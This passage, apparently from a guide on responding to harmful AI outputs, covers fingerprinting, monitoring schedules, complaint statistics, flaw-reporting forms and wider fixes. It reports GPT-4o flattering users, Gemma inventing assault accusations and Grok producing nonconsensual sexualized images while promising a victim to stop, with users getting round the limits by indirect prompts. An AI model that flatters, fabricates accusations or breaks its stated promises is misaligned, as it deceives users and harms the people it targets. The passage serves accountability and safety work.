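3. Do the same for every new upload and count how many of the 64 answers differ from those of the removed image.
4. Block the upload if the number is below a threshold, such as 10.

A copy with a slightly different size or brightness might differ in 3 answers, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about 32. A host that has removed an image can therefore block most later copies without another complaint. Such blocking would have helped in the experiment on X described earlier, in which removing one copy of an image left identical copies online.

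Fingerprints do not work well for newly generated outputs. If two users ask an image generator to undress the same woman, her pose, the lighting and the background may differ, and so will the fingerprints. A threshold loose enough to match both images would also match many harmless photographs. Text has the same problem, since "convicted of fraud" and "found guilty of swindling clients" share almost no words.

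The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty with text in 2019, in a case that an Austrian politician brought against Facebook. It held that a court can order a host to remove posts that repeat an unlawful statement in slightly different words, but only if the host doesn't have to assess each one independently. The semantic filter proposed earlier for Anna Berg would have to make that kind of assessment.

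Fingerprints are still useful before and after generation. A developer can block further edits of a reported photograph, although users can upload a different photograph of the same person. Once a user posts a generated image, social networks can fingerprint it and stop others from sharing it, but the model can still make new images despite both measures.

### Grok after the January restrictions

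The largest test of a patch against sexualized images came in 2026. At the turn of the year, many users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. O’Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok made three million sexualized images in ten days, including roughly 23,000 of children. Chan (2026) described the backlash on 6 January in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, and X then announced limits on sexualized content and image editing.

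Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in January over sexualized deepfakes of her. In an interview that PBS broadcast, she said Grok had confirmed that she didn't consent and had promised to stop, but that the images continued. A chatbot's promise in one conversation doesn't change the model or its filters, so complaining to it doesn't affect what other users get unless the developer has connected it to a complaints system.

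A think tank soon tested the new limits by analysing user-generated Grok content in mid-January, and found that the overwhelming majority of its sample showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). This is weak evidence about the limits, because nudity alone doesn't establish that an image shows a real person who didn't consent.

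Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts about people and told it that those people had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes' summary of the figures, Grok made sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or that the images would humiliate them. Five days later, it made sexualized images in response to 29 of 43 prompts (67%). Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

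The fall from 82% to 67% may not reflect any improvement. Even if nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The reporters also designed their prompts to resemble abuse, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. But the refusals by competing systems suggest that xAI, Grok's developer, could have blocked these requests.

It is harder to tell whether the limits moved the harm elsewhere. They applied to Grok's public output on X, but users can also ask the chatbot for images in private. If public images became rarer, some users may have stopped making them and others may have continued in private. The Reuters test can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no results from before the limits, and only the company has the logs needed to do so.

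In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that one was of St. Clair, who had sued five months earlier, and that users got around the restrictions by describing what they wanted indirectly. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the deepfakes could date from before January, and those would be old files the company failed to remove rather than new output from Grok. Canada's privacy commissioner, who was investigating xAI, had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

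xAI has also gone after a user. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported in July that the company was suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. This might deter others, but it does nothing to limit what the system will make.

In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. They allege that the company knowingly failed to block such images while advertising strong protections. Scripps News reported the suits on 23 November in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), so the courts have not yet had time to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

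### When one repair strengthens another fault

Displacement can also happen inside a model. Image classifiers often rely on *shortcuts*, clues that happen to match the right answer in the training data. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures called UrbanCars to study what happens when a model can use two shortcuts. The model had to decide whether a car was an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the car's type in 95% of the training pictures.

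A model with ordinary training lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy when the background was misleading and 11 when the object was misleading. The researchers then tried several methods to stop the model from relying on the object alone, without addressing the background. One method, which rebalanced the training pictures, succeeded completely, but the loss from a misleading background rose to 60 points. Applying the same method to both the object and the background reduced the losses to less than 5 points each, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

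In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a simplified model in which each clue counts as a weighted vote. For example, the car's shape might have a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5. The model is right if the votes for the correct answer outweigh those against it.

| Shortcuts still in use | Misleading background, helpful object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|
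| Both | 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, right | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5, wrong |
| Background only | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong |
| Object only | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, right | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, right |

Removing the object shortcut helps in the worst case, raising the total from −2.5 to −1. But it turns a right answer into a wrong one when the object had been compensating for the background. Alavi proves that in this simplified model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group, although it can harm other groups. The table also shows that removing the background shortcut alone is enough to make every answer right, because the car's shape then outweighs the object.

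This evidence is from image classifiers, and a chatbot's false accusations may not work the same way. But it suggests that if retraining after Anna Berg's complaint teaches a chatbot to ignore one misleading clue about who committed a crime, the chatbot may begin to accuse someone whom that clue had happened to protect. The developer should therefore also check answers about people who have never complained.

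### Calculating the net fall

Suppose a patch reduces the chatbot's false answers about Anna Berg from 300 a month to 60. That looks like an 80% fall. But the same company also offers a voice assistant that runs the unpatched model. Users who get a refusal from the chatbot ask the assistant another 1,000 questions about her, and at a rate of 3% it gives 30 new false answers. The net fall is

(300 − 60 − 30) / 300 = 70%.

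Google's AI Mode, which still offered to answer the liver-test questions, is a real example of such a sister product.

Suppose the assistant gave 20 false answers about her in the month before the patch and 50 in the month after it. As in the earlier embezzlement example, only the increase of 30 counts as displacement.

The developer should also allow for changes that would have happened anyway, as the kino.to study did. Suppose a model update in the same month reduced false accusations by a quarter in both products. The developer can see this from answers about similar people who never complained. Without the patch, the chatbot would then have given 225 false answers about Anna Berg and the assistant 15. So the patch prevented 165 false answers in the chatbot and added 35 in the assistant, a net reduction of 130. Anna Berg cares about the total reduction, whatever caused it, but the developer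 needs to know how much of it the patch caused to decide whether to use the same kind of patch again.

Counting accusations gives them all equal weight. If the 30 new answers accused her of child abuse, and the developer considered each one three times as harmful as an accusation of fraud, the remaining harm would be 60 + 90 = 150, and the net fall would be only 50%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the developer should report the unweighted counts too.

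Small samples can't distinguish an 80% fall from a 70% one. If the developer checks 1,000 of the chatbot's 10,000 monthly answers about her and finds 6 false ones, the true monthly number could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 130. Checking every answer with another model would give a much better estimate, if people review the answers it flags and a sample of those it passes.

### A monitoring schedule

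The accusations against Bernklau came back within days, while piracy took about five weeks to recover after kino.to closed. The developer should therefore test often at first and keep testing for at least three months.

| When | What to test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | The chatbot, its sister products, and answers about namesakes and similar people | The starting rates for every later comparison |
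| Daily for two weeks | 200 varied questions about Anna Berg | A patch that failed early or never worked |
| Weekly until the end of month three | The same questions, plus the sister products and the comparison group | Slow displacement to other products, accusations or people |
| Before and after any change to the model, prompt, filters or search index | The full set of harmful variants and benign neighbours | Patches that the change removed or weakened |
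| Every three months after that | A smaller version of the full set | New sources, and patches that are no longer needed |

If the developer has to put a crude block in place within the hour, it may not have time to measure the starting rates first. If it saves a copy of the unpatched system, it can measure them later.

The developer should decide in advance what result will trigger an investigation. With a remaining rate of 0.6%, a test of 200 answers will contain one or two false ones on average, so a single false answer doesn't warrant an investigation. If the developer investigates whenever it finds four or more, a daily test would detect a return to 3% about 85% of the time on the first day and 98% of the time within two days. About 3% of tests would raise a false alarm even if nothing had changed, so the developer should run a larger test before making a new patch.

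For each test, the record should include:

- the date, product, language and country
- the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, and the temperature
- the exact questions, and how many times the developer asked each one
- the full text of every false answer, whom it accused and of what
- the pages that the system retrieved for that answer
- the number of refusals and other failures on harmless questions
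- whether each filter ran, and how often it found a match

The number of questions matters as much as the number of failures, because three false answers in 100 is a failure rate 100 times higher than three in 10,000. The filter log is worth checking even when no false answers appear. If a filter that used to find ten matches a day now finds none, the model may have stopped making the accusation, or an update may have disconnected the filter. The developer can find out which by sending the filter a false sentence about Anna Berg that it should block.

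The developer should add new complaints to the same record and note whether the accusation has returned, has moved because of the patch, or was always there and the patch missed it. The record is sensitive because it links Anna Berg's name to fraud hundreds of times. The developer should limit who can read it, keep it out of training data and search indexes, and delete the text of old answers once only the counts are useful.

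## Deciding when a single patch is not enough

Anna Berg's complaint doesn't show how many other private people the chatbot has falsely accused, and waiting for more complaints is a poor way to find out.

### What a count of complaints leaves out

A harmful output leads to a complaint only if the victim sees it, recognizes the harm, knows where to report it and decides to do so. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses private people 10,000 times a month and insults 200 of its users a month. If the victims learn of 1% of the accusations and report 2% of those, the developer gets two complaints about the accusations. If one in ten of the insulted users complains, the developer gets 20 complaints about the insults, although the accusations are 50 times as common and do far more damage.

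Some people don't recognize a harmful answer when they see one. A patient with liver disease who is wrongly told that his blood test is normal would not know to complain. Users may even like the harmful behaviour. Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter people, it tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later admitted can favour agreeable answers.

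Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, want developers to collect users' reports and analyse them together, because users run into faults that nobody thought to test for. They accept that many people won't know they can report a problem, and that organized groups may flood the system with false reports. Social media is a poor substitute for a reporting system because it favours faults that make funny or shocking posts. GPT-4o's flattery suited social media because almost anyone could produce an absurd screenshot of it.

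Around the same time, Reddit users described people whose long conversations with ChatGPT seemed to have fed spiritual delusions, but no change followed as quickly. Dai and colleagues suspect the pattern was harder to see because each case appeared as a personal story. They also think the delusions were a more complicated problem than one bad update.

A popular post can also make a fault look more common than it is. If 5,000 people share one screenshot of a false accusation, the developer has evidence of only one false answer. The developer should count complaints as independent only when they come from unconnected people and concern separate outputs.

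### Testing whether complaints cluster in one group

Even if most victims stay silent, complaints can show that one group suffers more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group's share of the complaints exceeds its share of the users by more than a chosen factor, β. By Bayes' rule,

(group's share of complaints) / (group's share of users) = (group's complaint rate) / (average complaint rate).

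A group's complaint rate can be high because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily about the same harm. Suppose the number of complaints per harmful event is at most b times the average in any group. Then a group that exceeds the factor β must satisfy

(group's rate of harm) / (average rate of harm) ≥ β / b.

For β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

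The developer also has to rule out chance. One version of the test does this with a series of imaginary bets. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers about people are in Norwegian, and the developer wants to know whether Norwegian answers attract more than 15% of the complaints about invented crimes (β = 1.5). With a fixed size of bet, the test works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each complaint about a Norwegian answer, multiply the score by 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.
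3. For each complaint about an answer in another language, multiply it by 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.
4. Flag Norwegian if the score ever reaches 200.

If the true share is 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. The score then does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. A developer that tests 20 languages this way has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, even if it checks the scores after every complaint.

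Suppose that 16 of the first 40 complaints, spread evenly, concern Norwegian answers. The score is 1.85¹⁶ × 0.85²⁴ ≈ 381, so the test flags Norwegian. With β = 2, the multipliers are 1.8 and 0.8 and the score is only 57, so the same complaints don't yet show that Norwegian's share is more than double what it should be.

The result also depends on the value the developer assumes for b. If Norwegians complain at most 25% more readily than average, Norwegian answers cause harm at least 1.2 times as often. But news coverage of the Holmen case could easily have made Norwegians complain 50% more readily, and then the test would not show any extra harm.

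Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, using bets that adjust as reports arrive. Three versions of the test all flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and on β. The task was easier because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

In a simulation based on mortgage applications, where the differences between groups were smaller, the betting version needed roughly 400 to 640 complaints on average at β = 1.2 and thousands at β = 1.8. A developer with a few dozen complaints can therefore detect only large differences. The test would also miss a fault that harms every group equally, because each group's share of the complaints would stay the same.

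After Anna Berg's complaint, the developer can check more directly whether the fault is general by asking the chatbot about 1,000 private people who have never complained. If ten of the answers contain invented convictions, the developer knows the fault extends beyond her case without waiting for another complaint.

### Reporting a fault that several developers share

Other companies' chatbots may have the same fault, but a complaint to one company rarely reaches the rest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases, and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Someone who discovers a common fault therefore has to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms have 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

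Even the longer forms can omit information a developer needs. Developers told the researchers that to fix a fault, they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the person used it, and the person's location. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

Longpre and colleagues built a form called FLARE-AI that can send one report to many recipients. It has six required fields and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report. The person reporting can choose among them or just download the report, and the system keeps no copy. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

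The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organizations have committed to receiving reports through the form. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't make a recipient act. It could also harm someone like Anna Berg, because a report that quotes the accusation against her would spread it to a dozen more companies. Her report should go only to companies whose chatbots have repeated the accusation, but a description of the general fault, without her name, could go to all the companies.

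Outsiders who test whether a fault exists elsewhere also risk legal trouble. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, announced a framework that companies can use to authorize good-faith testing of AI systems and protect the testers. According to CyberScoop, the framework also covers research on AI safety and unintended outputs. It will help only where companies adopt it.

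### Three responses that went beyond one output

| | GPT-4o (2025) | Gemma (2025) | Google Photos (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Many users posted examples of extreme flattery | A US senator complained about an invented accusation | A user complained that the app had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas" |
| Time taken | Rollback began three days after full release and took about 24 hours | Google responded publicly two days after her letter | Google blocked the label soon afterwards, and the block was still there eight years later |
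| What changed | OpenAI restored the previous version | Google removed the model from one of its websites | The app stopped labelling gorillas and most other primates |
| What users lost | The update's intended improvements, such as fresher data | An easy way for developers to try the model | The ability to search their photos for these animals |

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and the trial with users looked good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had only these impressions to weigh against the good results, and it went ahead. It has since promised to add such tests and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

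Patching particular answers would have achieved little, because the flattery could appear in any conversation and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback was a good choice mainly because OpenAI had a recent version without the fault.

Google had no such version of Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. In a letter of 30 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a story about Robby Starbuck, who was already suing Google, and about her defending him (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) describes a second falsehood. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma made up an accusation and, she said, linked to fake news articles. Google replied that it had built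 Gemma for developers and researchers, not for factual questions.

TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reports that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, but kept it available through an API. The removal probably stopped some members of the public from using Gemma as a chatbot. But *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) quotes a second letter in which Senator Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right that removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect those applications.

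She also pointed out that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. That doesn't quite follow, because Gemini may have done better because of web search or filters that a downloaded model lacks. The withdrawal from AI Studio did not cover the next generation of models. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported that Google was offering the larger Gemma 4 models there, and that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times.

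The Google Photos block stopped the offensive label but did not address the cause. In *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023), two former employees said Google had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people. A similar fault later appeared in Google's Nest security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the fault before customers could use the feature.

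Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) found that the "gorilla" label was still blocked more than two years after the complaint. In 2023 The New York Times tested Google Photos on 44 images and found that it recognized cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons or monkeys. Apple's app also failed to recognize most primates. Google said that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

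By then Google may have repaired the underlying fault. The company said it had diversified its training images, and its search tool Google Lens matched a photo of a gorilla with other photos of gorillas, though it did not name the animal. But while the block was in place, users couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

### A rule for moving to a wider fix

A wider fix is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. To estimate the harm it could prevent, suppose the developer gets k independent complaints a month about one kind of harm, and each output that causes this harm has probability r of leading to a complaint. The system then produces about k/r such outputs a month.

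Let v be the share of these that the patches fail to stop. The developer can estimate it by testing harmful variants and people who have never complained. Let w be the probability that the patches stop working altogether, judging by how often the harm has recurred. If they keep working, a share v of the harm remains, and if they stop working, all of it returns. The expected number of harmful outputs left each month is

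M = (k/r) × [(1 − w)v + w].

The developer should choose the wider fix if

s × f × M > C,

where s is the severity of one harmful output, f is the share of M that the fix would remove, and C is its monthly cost to users, including any new faults. Both sides need the same unit, such as the loss of one harmless answer.

Suppose three people a month complain about invented crimes, and one false accusation in 1,000 leads to a complaint. Patches for individual complainants leave 90% of the accusations, and there is a 20% chance that they stop working. Then M = 3,000 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) = 2,760. If one false accusation is as bad as losing 100 harmless answers, two possible fixes compare as follows:

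| Wider fix | Share of accusations removed | Benefit, in harmless answers | Harmless answers lost a month | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a crime only if a retrieved source reports it | 80% | 220,800 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Refuse all questions about private people | 100% | 276,000 | 20 million | No |

The answer depends heavily on r, which nobody knows. If one accusation in 100 leads to a complaint, the benefit of the first fix drops to 22,080 and the fix is no longer worthwhile. The developer should therefore replace k/r with an estimate from its own sampling as soon as it can.

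The cases above differ mainly in f and C. OpenAI's rollback removed the new flattery, and C was low because the old version was ready. C was also low when Google withdrew Gemma, but f was small because most copies were out of Google's reach.

When a developer has to decide before it can estimate these numbers, it can use rougher signs. The thresholds here are judgement calls.

| Sign | A patch may be enough | Start a wider fix |
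|---|---|---|
| Severity | The victim can undo most of the damage | Someone could die, or the output sexualizes a child |
| Independent complaints | One, and sampling finds no other victims | Two or more, or sampling finds other victims |
| Harmful variants | Under 5% of those that failed before still fail | Over 20% still fail |
| Recurrence | None in three months | The output returns twice, or once for an unknown reason |
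| Cost of withdrawal | Many people rely on the feature and nothing can replace it | An earlier version or a narrower feature would serve most users |

If the harm is severe, one confirmed complaint is enough to justify starting a wider fix. Otherwise, two signs in the right-hand column seem a reasonable minimum. Grok's image editing would easily have qualified for a wider fix after its January restrictions, when it still complied with most of the prompts in Reuters' tests.

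### Keeping a temporary patch temporary

Wider fixes are slow and can create new faults. GPT-4o's flattery came from a general update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. OpenAI suspects that together these changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. A developer that rushes to retrain its chatbot after Anna Berg's complaint could make it worse for all its users, including her.

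A patch can reduce harm while a wider fix is under way, which is a good reason to patch first but not to stop there. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday, which it said reduced much of the harm. It began the rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. If a wider fix for invented crimes takes three months, a patch that cuts false answers about Anna Berg from 300 a month to 30 prevents 810 of them in the meantime.

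Once the complaints stop, developers may feel no urgency about the wider fix. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Google Photos team after the 2015 complaint, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to search for gorillas and that another mistake would do serious harm. That was a sound argument for the block in 2015, but it did not show how long the block should last.

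Each temporary patch should therefore have a record that makes someone responsible for ending it. For Anna Berg, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer, and a deputy who takes over if the engineer leaves |
| Reason | The complaint, and the evidence that she has no conviction |
| Suspected cause | The model invents details about people it knows little about (unconfirmed) |
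| Coverage | The chatbot, but not yet the voice assistant |
| Known faults | 0.3% of answers about her are still false, and the patch blocks 1% of harmless ones |
| How to undo it | Remove one rule from the output filter |
| Wider fix | Require a source for any criminal accusation, with a named manager and a due date |
| Early review | Any recurrence, or a similar complaint from someone else |
| Expiry date | Three months after the patch starts |

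On the expiry date, the owner should leave the patch on, in case the falsehood comes back, and test a copy of the system without it, using the full set of variants. If the false conviction no longer appears in a large enough test, the owner can remove the patch. If it does, someone other than the owner should decide whether to renew the patch and record why. A second renewal should require approval from a manager who can pay for the wider fix or withdraw the feature. If the gorilla block had come with a one-year expiry date, Google would have had to justify keeping it seven times by May 2023.
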